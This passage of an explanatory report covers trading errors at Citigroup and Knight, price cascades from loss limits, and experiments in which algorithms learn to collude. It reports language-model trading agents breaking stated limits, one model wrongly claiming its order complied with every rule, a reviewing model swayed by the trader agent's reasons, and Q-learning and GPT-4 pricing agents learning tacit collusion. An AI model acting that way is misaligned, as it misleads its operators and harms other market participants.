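Citigroup's basket was a mistyped order. Operators can also enter the order they intended but rely on a limit that is not there. And an order that is sound on its own can do harm when many operators give it at the same time.

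| Case | What the people ordered | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, May 2022 | $58 million of shares, typed as 58 million units | Mistyped |
| Citigroup, May 2018 | 2 million shares at any price | Missing a limit the operator took for granted |
| Futures order, May 2010 | 75,000 contracts at any price | Missing a limit, though the fund chose the setting |
| Small investors' stop orders, May 2010 | A sale if the price falls far enough | Sound alone, harmful together |
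| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 212 ordinary customer orders | None in the order; faulty software |
| Citigroup, May 2021 | One client order for a single stock | None in the order; faulty software |

The PRA describes the 2018 case as one of several earlier incidents at Citigroup. A client was moving shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price. The trader set no price limit, relying on the sale to offset the purchase, which would have made the missing limit harmless. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its maximum order size. The staff handling rejections saw only the purchase and did not know it was half of a pair. They split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares of it just before the close. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup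 lost $2.7 million.

In a 2021 case at Citigroup, the order was fine, but the bank had asked its technicians to switch off a duplicated check, and a bug switched off other checks as well. The system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same stock, more than a million in all. No internal alarm went off because it depended on one of the disabled checks.

Operators can also be wrong about whether a limit is fixed. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in a price-quoting system about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's rules required. The traders did not know they needed approval. AI trading software can also have limits that it does not enforce. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of the safeguards in language-model agents that trade options, describes a system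 with advertised caps on order value and quantity. The caps exist in its code, but the routines that check option orders never use them, so nothing limits the size of an option order.

Enforcement records are a poor guide to how common each fault is, because regulators bring cases against firms that broke a rule. If a thousand investors each place a sensible stop order and the orders together cause harm, no investor has broken a rule. The records will therefore consist mostly of mistyped orders and missing controls, even if harm from combined sensible orders is just as common.

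### Orders written as sentences

Citigroup's trader confused two boxes on a form. Someone who tells a language-model agent to "sell $58 million of European shares" cannot make that mistake, because the unit is in the sentence. The agent might also compare the sale with the client's trade and question a total of $444 billion.

Missing limits, however, become easier to overlook. An order form can have a box for the lowest acceptable price, and a trader can see that it is empty. An instruction to cut a holding "without moving the price much" has no such box, and the manager may learn how the agent interpreted that phrase only from the trades. The instruction also contains no number that software could check against a cap, so the cap has to apply to the agent's orders. If the manager writes a cap into the instruction, it works only when the agent obeys it and calculates correctly.

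*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models followed written rules while trading shares and cryptocurrencies at live prices with imaginary money for 30 days in April and May 2026. Some of the rules were hard constraints, such as a maximum of five times leverage (exposure relative to the account's own money) and a limit on how much of the account could be in any one asset. A separate program checked every decision. The proportion of decisions that respected the hard constraints ranged from 61.3 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 88.8 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

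In many breaches of the cap on single assets, the agents considered the rule but made mistakes when combining their existing holdings, planned purchases and price changes. An agent's returns did not show how well it followed the rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both earned about 5.7 per cent, but DeepSeek-V3.2 kept to the hard constraints in 87.7 per cent of its decisions, compared with 68.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

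Newer models still break stated rules. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested them in simulated ten-day trading sessions with rules modelled on those of real markets, such as a ban on buying and reselling a share on the same day. A fixed program rejected any order that broke a rule or exceeded what the account could support. The last column below excludes sessions in which a model placed no orders, because the published average counts those as perfect compliance.

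| Model | Orders rejected, average | Sessions without any order | Orders rejected in the other sessions, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 23% |

GPT-6 Astra's apparent lead came largely from staying out of the market. Some rejections were also hard to avoid, because the standard prompt left out details such as how many shares the account had bought that day. Even in a smaller set of trials with full details, the program rejected 7.8 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's orders and 12.3 per cent of Claude Fable's.

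The wording of the instruction may matter too. When the prompt described an aggressive trader, the program rejected 14.6 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's orders, compared with 3.2 per cent when it described a conservative one. The two groups faced different price paths, so the comparison is only suggestive. In another example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model, noted that a share had risen 15.4 per cent, well beyond the 10 per cent daily limit. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

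These experiments involve stated limits and provide no evidence on whether an agent would ask about an unclear order. In *ReguSim* the model can only buy, sell, sell short, buy back or hold, so it cannot ask its operator a question. An agent that asks "How far may the price fall?" would remove much of the danger of a missing limit, but nobody can yet assume that trading agents do this.

One response is to set limits that the model cannot affect. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), on agents that bet on future events, cites earlier findings that risk guidance in a prompt is unreliable. Its system passes every order through ordinary software with five fixed constraints, including caps on each trade and on total exposure, and a halt on new positions after large losses. If an agent miscalculates and its order breaks a constraint, the software refuses the order and records the reason.

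### Would a person in the loop prevent it?

Many proposals for AI agents rely on a human in the loop, a person who must approve important actions. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* counts a system as having an external limit if it has either a cap the agent cannot remove or a mandatory human confirmation. The Citigroup case is a good reason not to treat the two as equal, because the trader approved the order even though the final box, a mandatory confirmation, displayed $196 billion.

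Frequent warnings make approval less reliable. In November 2020 another trader on the same Citigroup desk closed a pop-up about price limits because it often appeared for unimportant reasons. That time there was a real problem, because a software update had wrongly applied price limits meant for clients' orders. A month earlier, the bank's compliance staff had found that managers in its share-trading business were not monitoring when traders overrode soft limits.

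The usual reply, that the fault lay in the design of the blocks, is clearly right about hard limits. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. A block on orders larger than 95 per cent of a stock's average daily volume would have done the same, and London already applied one to orders that bypassed the algorithms. Citigroup added both blocks within 11 days of the accident and lowered the cap on a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

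The case for better pop-ups is weaker. The FCA argues that well-designed ones give traders a chance to pause and review an order, and listing 711 warnings in a window with room for 18 was plainly bad design. But the final confirmation was short and showed the correct total, and it still didn't stop the order. It might have worked if the trader had not just dismissed hundreds of other warnings, or had been required to type the total instead of clicking OK, but this accident isn't enough evidence to tell.

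Hard limits miss smaller errors. If the trader had entered $580 million by adding a zero, the basket would have been under the $4 billion cap, and soft warnings would have been the only safeguard. A much lower cap would catch that mistake but would also stop genuine large orders, and firms then come under pressure to raise it, as Citigroup did with its price control in 2020.

A person also ended the Citigroup accident. Orders worth $24.6 billion were still active when the trader cancelled, and no automatic control had suspended them. Enforcement files do not record the times when someone read a warning and pressed "Cancel all", so we cannot tell from them how often human approval works. They do show that it can fail several times in a row on a very large error, so it is unsafe as the only barrier.

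Operators could have a second language model approve orders, but the trading agent's explanation may sway it. Luo and colleagues had models review 256 recorded orders, half of which broke a rule or an account limit. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it was given the rules, the account and the order. When it was also given the trading agent's reasons, it approved 19. Adding an explicit instruction to check the order reduced that to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect of this kind.

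### Responsibility

In both cases, the regulators held the firms responsible. In Britain, the FCA fined Citigroup's subsidiary £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after discounts for settling early. Fortune (2024) put the total at $79 million and reported that the trader had not been publicly identified. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

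British rules require a firm to have systems that prevent erroneous orders, so the offence was the lack of adequate controls, which the typing error exposed. The FCA calculated its fine accordingly. It took 15 per cent of the revenue that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced the block that London lacked, then reduced this for cooperation, repairs and early settlement, among other things. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. It also criticised the bank for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them.

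The German regulator BaFin fined another Citigroup subsidiary €12.975 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London, but Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* reports that BaFin still held it responsible for the design of its trading system. By the same reasoning, a firm would find it hard to blame the supplier of an AI agent, although the London supplier belonged to the same banking group.

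Knight paid a $12 million penalty, a small fraction of its trading loss, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The rule requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had instead signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC called the statement defective but accepted that the wording was a drafting error.

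Both penalties were for something a single firm failed to do, such as cap baskets or review an installation. The British ban on contributing to disorderly trading could in principle apply more widely. But if twenty firms with working caps all gave the same reasonable instruction on the same morning, a regulator would struggle to say which of them should have acted differently.

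## Theory: how sound rules add up to a crash

Many funds limit their losses with a stop order or a similar instruction to sell once a price has fallen by a set amount. One such sale can trigger another, as in the earlier example with three agents. With a thousand funds, the chain may die out quickly or run through all of them. A simple formula shows what determines the outcome.

### The strength of the feedback

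Let g stand for the strength of the feedback:

g = traders who reach their loss limit per dollar of price fall × shares each of them sells × price impact per share

The units cancel, so g is a plain number. It is the further fall, in dollars, that each dollar of price fall causes through the loss limits. Suppose bad news first lowers the price by S dollars. The loss limits add a fall of gS, that fall triggers more limits and adds g²S, and so on. If g is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total is

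S + gS + g²S + … = S ÷ (1 − g)

If g is 1 or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the one before, and the selling continues until the sellers run out.

If 1,000 funds own a $100 share and set loss limits one cent apart, from $99.99 down to $90.00, each dollar the price falls reaches 100 limits. If each fund's sale lowers the price by 0.8 cents, g is 100 × $0.008, or 0.8. Bad news takes $1 off the price, so 100 funds sell and lower it by another 80 cents. That makes 80 more funds sell, which lowers the price by another 64 cents, and so on until it has fallen about $5 in total. If each sale lowers the price by 1 cent instead, g is 1. The first 100 sales take off another dollar, so another 100 funds sell, and then another 100, until all 1,000 have sold and the price is down $11.

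| Price drop per sale | g | Funds that sell, about | Total fall, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | 0.5 | 200 | $2 |
| 0.8 cents | 0.8 | 500 | $5 |
| 0.9 cents | 0.9 | 1,000 | $10 |
| 1 cent | 1.0 | 1,000 | $11 |
| 1.2 cents | 1.2 | 1,000 | $13 |

The funds follow the same rules in every row, and only the number of bids waiting in the order book differs. A fund that tested its loss limit in a deep market would therefore have learned little about how the limit works in a thin one.

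Once g reaches 1, the size of the original bad news hardly matters. A one-cent fall would reach the first limit and trigger a sale, which would push the price down to the next limit, and so on until the price was $10.01 lower. Anyone looking for news big enough to explain the crash would find none.

### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is buyers. Suppose that for every dollar the price falls, bargain hunters buy as many shares as 30 of the funds own. Net selling per dollar then drops from 100 funds' holdings to 70. In the market where each sale lowers the price by 1 cent, g falls from 1 to 0.7, and the price drops by about $3.33 instead of $11.

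This works only if the buyers are as fast as the sellers. If the funds sell within seconds but the buyers need an hour to find out whether the company is in trouble, g stays at 1 for that hour. The price falls by $11 and then recovers when the buyers arrive, roughly as it does in a flash crash.

The formula also treats g as constant. Real loss limits may bunch at certain prices, and price impact grows when market makers cancel their orders. Traders who expect forced selling may sell ahead of it, which adds to the fall even if they have no loss limits themselves. Funds keep their limits private, so nobody can look up g for a real market and use it to predict a crash. The formula is more useful for showing which changes make a crash more likely.

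### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent. President Reagan appointed a commission to find out why, and its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) gave a prominent role to portfolio insurance, a strategy that works like a loss limit spread over many small steps.

*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007), a Federal Reserve study, explains how portfolio insurance worked. A computer model calculated how much of a portfolio to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market, with fewer shares as the market fell and more as it rose. This let the investor keep most of the gain from a rise while limiting the loss from a fall. The firms that ran these programs usually sold index futures, which was cheaper than selling the shares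 themselves.

According to the Task Force, a typical model called for selling more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall, and portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Each 1 per cent fall therefore called for at least $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion of sales. If sales of that size pushed the market down another 1 per cent, g was 1. This is hard to check because many other investors were selling on the same days.

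The insurers could not sell as fast as their models required. By Friday 16 October the market had fallen about 10 per cent, so they should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that it should sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday. That day the insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and $1.7 billion of shares, only a small part of what the models required. Other trading firms saw this backlog and sold ahead of it, hoping to buy back more cheaply.

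As in 2010, arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into the stock market. On Monday afternoon the exchange's automated order system fell behind, and many arbitrageurs stopped. Without their purchases, futures fell even further than shares.

Carlson quotes a Wall Street Journal article from a week before the crash, which reported concern that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". But each insurer assumed that it could sell large amounts quickly with little effect on the price, which may have been true of one insurer selling alone. The Task Force calls this assumption an "illusion of liquidity", and adds that pension funds had bought more shares because they trusted the insurance to get them out in time. Some investors would buy shares that had become cheap, but they did not trade by formula and needed time to study the prices.

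Staff at the futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), argued that the cascade theory described at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, which resulted from the market's fall rather than caused it. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which draws on the regulator's data, attributes only 12 to 24 per cent of selling in S&P 500 futures to portfolio insurance. The Task Force puts the share at 43 per cent on 19 October.

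The insurers' $4 billion was 21 per cent of all futures sales that day, but 43 per cent of the sales that the Task Force could trace to traders other than market makers. The higher figure better reflects the pressure on the price, because the market makers bought $5.7 billion and sold $5.5 billion, and so absorbed almost none of the other traders' selling.

Later prices give the CFTC's view more support. The Dow stood at about 2,500 on 14 October, closed at 1,738 on the 19th, and settled between 1,900 and 2,000 later in the year, so about two thirds of the fall or more lasted. Forced selling can explain why the market fell so fast and so far below the level where it settled, but it explains the lasting part of the fall less well. Carlson also points to problems that would have made any large fall worse, including record demands for collateral and trade confirmations that arrived more than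 an hour late.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds suffered record losses. Many of them were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market should have cancelled out. The wider market barely moved on the first two days of heavy losses.

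Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The size of each position was

weight = −(the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday) ÷ number of shares

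The minus sign means the strategy bought yesterday's losers. Many funds traded with borrowed money, so the table also shows results at 8:1 leverage. At that level, $25 million of a fund's own money supports $100 million of purchases and $100 million of bets against other shares.

| Date in August 2007 | Basic strategy | At 8:1 leverage, about |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.3% |
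| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.7% |

The basic strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52 per cent in 2006, so these moves were extraordinary. Yet the strategy lost only 0.43 per cent over the whole week.

Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund sold its positions in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage debt. This moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their risk, which the researchers call "prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", because so many did it at once. Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this account. If the losses had come from lasting bad news about the companies, prices would not have recovered so quickly.

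Leverage makes the feedback stronger because it increases how much each fund sells. If the fund with $25 million of its own money loses $1 million and wants to stay at 8:1, it has to close about $8 million of positions. Funds had a reason to borrow more over the years. The simulated strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, so a fund needed much larger positions to make the same profit.

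Khandani and Lo (2008) studied the episode again in a second paper, also called *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, this time using transaction data. They found signs that funds had been unwinding similar portfolios since July, and that traders acting as market makers began withdrawing money on 8 August. In the formula's terms, the funds were selling more while each sale moved the price further.

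All this evidence is indirect, and both papers include a warning that readers should be sceptical. The first sales may have been forced, or several managers may each have decided to borrow less as a precaution. The simulated strategy also showed no stress in August 1998, when forced selling ruined bond funds. Such a chain may have become possible only because similar share funds grew after 1998.

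### Why no single trader fixes it

In the example where g is 0.8, each fund that sells lowers the price by 0.8 cents for all 1,000 funds. If they all started with equal holdings, the seller bears only about a thousandth of that loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker.

Suppose one fund cancels its loss limit to reduce the fall for everyone. The fund loses its own protection, but g drops only from 0.8 to 0.7992, and the total fall only from $5.00 to about $4.98 a share.

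Agreements are hard to maintain for the same reason. Khandani and Lo point out that if all funds promised to borrow less, each could profit by breaking the promise while the others kept it. Unless someone enforces the agreement, competition pushes borrowing back up.

Buyers may not stop a cascade, even though anyone who buys near the bottom gains from the recovery. Khandani and Lo report that many long-term investors made money in August 2007, while those who cut their positions during the month did worst. But traders can't easily tell a cascade from bad news that other people have already heard. Funds that trade with borrowed money may also be unable to wait, because their lenders can demand repayment before prices recover.

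Mistaken beliefs can add to the problem. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) models traders who each follow the best plan given their own beliefs, but who may misjudge how much their trades move the price. Such traders can cause very brief crashes without expecting them. The paper cites a count of 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. Better estimates of price impact might prevent some of these crashes. But they would not remove the externality, because a fund that knew exactly how much its sale hurt others would still have little reason to hold back.

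### Shared models and data

Loss limits link traders through the price. Traders can also act together because they use the same model or data, even if none of them watches or copies the others. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 funds use a model that misreads a headline, and all 300 sell. Each sale lowers the price by 0.8 cents, so the price falls by $2.40 before anyone reaches a loss limit.

Shared models can also strengthen the feedback. If the funds calculate their loss limits in similar ways, the limits will be closer together. With limits half a cent apart instead of one cent, the price reaches 200 of them for each dollar it falls, and g doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. All 1,000 funds then sell, and an initial fall of $1 grows to $9 instead of $5.

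Khandani and Lo describe how this could have happened before August 2007. The funds searched the same historical data for patterns, so they tended to find the same ones and make the same bets. Many also measured risk with standard software from a few suppliers. The funds had little idea how many others held similar positions. Keeping trades secret stops others from copying them, but it also makes this overlap harder to notice.

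*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, applies the concern to trading software built on neural networks. Hall expects money to flow to whichever design performs best, leaving little reason to fund alternatives. Human traders each understand only part of the market, and their different blind spots help keep it diverse. Hall also recalls an experiment in which a change to a picture of a panda, too small for people to see, made a network label it a gibbon. A small change in prices might similarly turn a "buy" into a "strong sell" at every firm running the same network.

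Hall presents this as an intuition about future systems, and accepts that a market of neural networks could turn out to be as diverse as today's. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, ranks model uniformity third among the features of AI that could worsen a financial crisis, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI and the reliance on a few suppliers. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) proposes a model that links the diversity of agents to liquidity and volatility, but its illustrative data do not test that link. The case that shared models cause crashes therefore rests mainly on the mechanism and on the indirect evidence from 2007.

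### Simulated markets with simple traders

Researchers can drop some of the formula's simplifications by using agent-based models. They write rules for many artificial traders, let them trade in a simulated order book, and observe the resulting prices.

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) describes a simulation based on the crash of 6 May 2010. Its traders are "zero-intelligence" agents, which place orders by simple random rules. The researchers added a distressed fund and set its holdings and selling behaviour so that it would sell as much as the large seller did in 2010. The fund starts to sell at step 20,000, and the volume of waiting bids drops sharply. Just before step 60,000, the bids briefly almost disappear, and the price crashes and then recovers.

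The model reproduces the crash and recovery, but not the long period of volatility that followed the real crash, because its traders have no lasting reaction to the crash. It also produces large price moves far more often than a bell curve would predict, as real markets do. This is weak support for its account of the crash, since these moves occur even in simulations without a crash. The more useful finding is that a heavy seller and a temporary shortage of bids are enough to cause a crash, without panic or clever strategy.

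In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2014) obtained flash crashes from a different set of rules. The slower traders in their model switch between betting that prices will return to fundamental value and betting that trends will continue. Adding high-frequency traders made prices more volatile and was central to the crashes, because these traders sometimes widened the spread and sold at the same time. When the high-frequency traders cancelled orders more often, crashes became more frequent but shorter. A rule against rapid cancellation might therefore make crashes fewer but longer.

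Both models produce something that looks like a flash crash, but the main causes differ, so a realistic price chart is not enough to show that a model's explanation is right. Researchers also need to compare the behaviour of its traders with real transaction records.

### When algorithms make markets steadier

Trading algorithms often make markets work better. Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy that buys shares others have been selling and sells shares others have been buying. Like a market maker, it adds liquidity and reduces price swings. They suggest that the growth of funds using such strategies may help explain why US share prices became less volatile over the preceding decade. Hall expects software that trades on fundamental value to bring prices closer to that value in normal times.

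Both effects are possible because the same funds can be buyers on most days and sellers in a crisis. In the earlier example, for each dollar the price fell, bargain hunters bought the same amount that 30 funds sold, which kept g at 0.7. If losses force them to stop buying, g rises to 1. If they have to sell that amount instead, g rises to 1.3. A study of average trading conditions could correctly find that these traders improve liquidity, because the days when they switch sides are rare.

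The benefits in calm periods can also make a later crash worse. Khandani and Lo note that strategies like these reduce price swings, and that funds then use the low volatility to justify borrowing more. When losses come, each fund has more to sell.

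## Experiments in which learning algorithms come to collude

Trading algorithms can learn to collude tacitly even when each firm's only instruction is to earn as much as possible. Their operators profit from the collusion while other people are harmed, so they have less reason to prevent it than to prevent a crash, which usually loses money for the operators whose programs set it off.

### How Q-learning works

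Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The program keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values. Each one estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking a certain action in a certain situation. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It looks up the current situation, such as the prices both firms charged in the last round.
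2. It picks the action with the highest Q-value, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
3. It records the profit and the new situation.
4. It updates the Q-value of the action it took and leaves the rest of the table alone.

The update is

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the new situation)

where α is the weight on new experience and δ is how much next round's profit counts today. Take α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and suppose the Q-value of a price cut is 6.40. The cut earns 0.363 this round but leads to a situation whose best value is only 6.20, because the rival tends to respond with a low price. The new value is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.363 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.38. Many such updates steer the program away from price cuts, though nothing in it represents a threat or an agreement.

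### The pricing experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two of these programs set prices for rival firms. Each unit costs 1 to make. In every round both firms choose among 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the previous round's prices, which gives a table of 3,375 Q-values. The quantity a firm sells is

e^(4 × (2 − own price)) ÷ (1 + e^(4 × (2 − own price)) + e^(4 × (2 − rival's price)))

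The formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1.47 (competition) | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Both 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| A cuts to 1.60, B stays at 1.80 | 0.363 | 0.218 |
| Both 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 |

Cutting its price from 1.80 raises firm A's profit by 11 per cent for one round. If both firms considered only the current round's profit, they would keep undercutting each other until they reached about 1.47, where neither gains by changing its price alone.

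The programs began by choosing prices at random and did so less often as time went on. In the main version, about two thirds of their choices were still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2 per cent after a million. Each session ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. By then, profits averaged 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level over 1,000 sessions. This average stayed between 70 and 90 per cent when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of random exploration.

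High prices alone do not prove collusion, because poorly trained programs might have missed the chance to undercut. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for one round and watched the response. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13 per cent in the next round, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically costing the program that made it 3 or 4 per cent of its long-run profit.

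After a small forced price cut, both programs went on to charge even less. This makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as drift back to a resting point. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, earned little more than the competitive profit. With δ lowered to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, the gain fell from 85 to 16 per cent. This is good evidence that the prospect of a price war kept prices high.

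### Trading on private information

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied whether learning algorithms come to collude in a simulated financial market. A few speculators, played by Q-learning programs, know an asset's fundamental value. They trade with noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to that value, and with investors who respond to the price but not to information. A market maker sets the price, trying to limit both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

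Speculators compete by buying more, which pushes the price toward the true value and shrinks everyone's profit. In a simplified example, two speculators know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| | Shares each buys | Price rises by | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 |
| Colluding | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 |

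Either speculator could make $20,250 by buying 4,500 shares while the other bought only 3,000, so the arrangement lasts only if something discourages them from doing this. While it lasts, the people selling to the speculators lose more, and the price moves only half of the way to the true value instead of two thirds, which leaves everyone who relies on the price with worse information.

The simulated programs earned more than competing speculators would in a wide range of conditions. When there was little noise trading and the investors who ignore information strongly influenced the price, the programs learned to punish heavy trading. They could not see one another's orders, but an unusually large price move was a sign that somebody had traded too heavily. They all then traded aggressively for a time, which cut everybody's profit.

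Heavy noise trading hides such cheating. Dou and colleagues prove that rational speculators could not keep up this kind of collusion under those conditions, yet the programs still made excess profits because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trading has more variable results than cautious trading. After a run of bad luck, a program gives an aggressive strategy a low Q-value and stops using it, so it never corrects the estimate. Good luck has no lasting effect, because the program keeps using the strategy and later results average the luck out. Over time all the programs drop their aggressive strategies and trade cautiously, which benefits them jointly.

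In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) calls learned punishment "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". Less noise strengthens the punishment but weakens the flaw, and Goldstein reports that collusion disappeared at moderate noise levels. Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and prices less informative. Dou and colleagues describe the work as a qualitative proof of concept, so it does not estimate how large these losses would be in a real market.

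### Algorithms that plan ahead

The programs in that simulation only react to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, gives the programs a planning module that estimates how an action now will change the situations they face later. The paper also adds trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every mispricing.

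When good news raises the asset's value, the speculators buy together and push the price above that value. The rise attracts trend followers. The speculators then sell at the inflated price, the price falls back to the true value, and the trend followers lose money. The scheme works in reverse after bad news.

Building a bubble together is harder to coordinate than simply holding back. Once the price is far too high, each speculator gains by selling before the others. If one sells early, no large bubble forms, and the others have little profit to withhold as punishment. The programs nonetheless coordinated without communicating, using rules that combined several price triggers. Where trend following was strong, this made the market much more fragile.

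The feedback is the same as in a cascade of loss limits, but here the programs profit from triggering it. The result requires enough trend followers. Investors who repeatedly lost money this way would have good reason to stop, although new ones might replace them. Bubbles can also form among language-model traders without any such scheme.

### Language models and the wording of instructions

A language model can set prices without a table or long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each round, an agent read its recent prices and profits and the notes it had written for itself, then chose a price. Pairs of agents reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds.

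Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned cooperating with the competitor. The first added that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the second added that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were noticeably higher with the first. Agents given the first version also expressed more concern about starting a price war in their written plans, which may explain the difference.

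Few managers would see any legal significance in a reminder to protect profits. A firm could even select for collusion by accident if it tried several wordings and kept the most profitable one. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. Whatever its exact size, the effect shows that a harmless-looking phrase can change the prices a whole market pays.

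### Slow training, few rivals and simple programs

Critics often say that Q-learning is too slow to matter. In a typical setting, the pricing programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train their programs in simulation first.

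When each trained program was paired with a new opponent, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, so most of the coordination had been specific to the old pair. But the gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Trading is also much faster than retail pricing, so millions of rounds could take place within days or hours. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that language models avoid the training delay altogether because they are already trained and take instructions in ordinary language.

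Collusion also weakens as the number of rivals grows. In the pricing experiment, the gain dropped to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. Part of the drop came from poorer learning, since four firms require a table of over 750,000 Q-values. With more exploration, three firms reached nearly 75 per cent. A firm that kept entering and leaving the market at random was a greater obstacle to collusion. The gain fell below 60 per cent, and undercutting was often profitable. These results are weak evidence about markets with dozens of active traders.

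The criticism about simple programs is the hardest to answer. Every speculator in the simulation by Dou and colleagues used the same algorithm with the same settings. They argue that real firms may end up with similar systems, because many build on the same underlying models. They accept that a better algorithm could break up the collusion that comes from the learning flaw, but expect firms to avoid upgrading, since an arms race would leave all of them with little profit. That reply is weak, because a firm that upgrades first earns more until the others catch up, and trading firms have long competed this way. Collusion based on learned punishment looks sturdier, because the pricing programs were already close to the best response to each other, leaving a cleverer rival little to exploit.

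Goldstein considers the experiments more credible than laboratory studies of people, because an algorithm cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. That may be true of a Q-learning program, but it does not make the simulated market realistic. Calvano and colleagues are more cautious, saying their analysis cannot be applied to financial markets as it stands and that rivals with different kinds of algorithms might find it harder to coordinate.

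### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations using it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, most of which appeared around the time the software came out.

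Stations that adopt pricing algorithms may differ from those that do not, for instance because they expect higher profits anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption at the level of the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, an early version of their study found no change in margins when one station adopted and a 28 per cent increase when both did.

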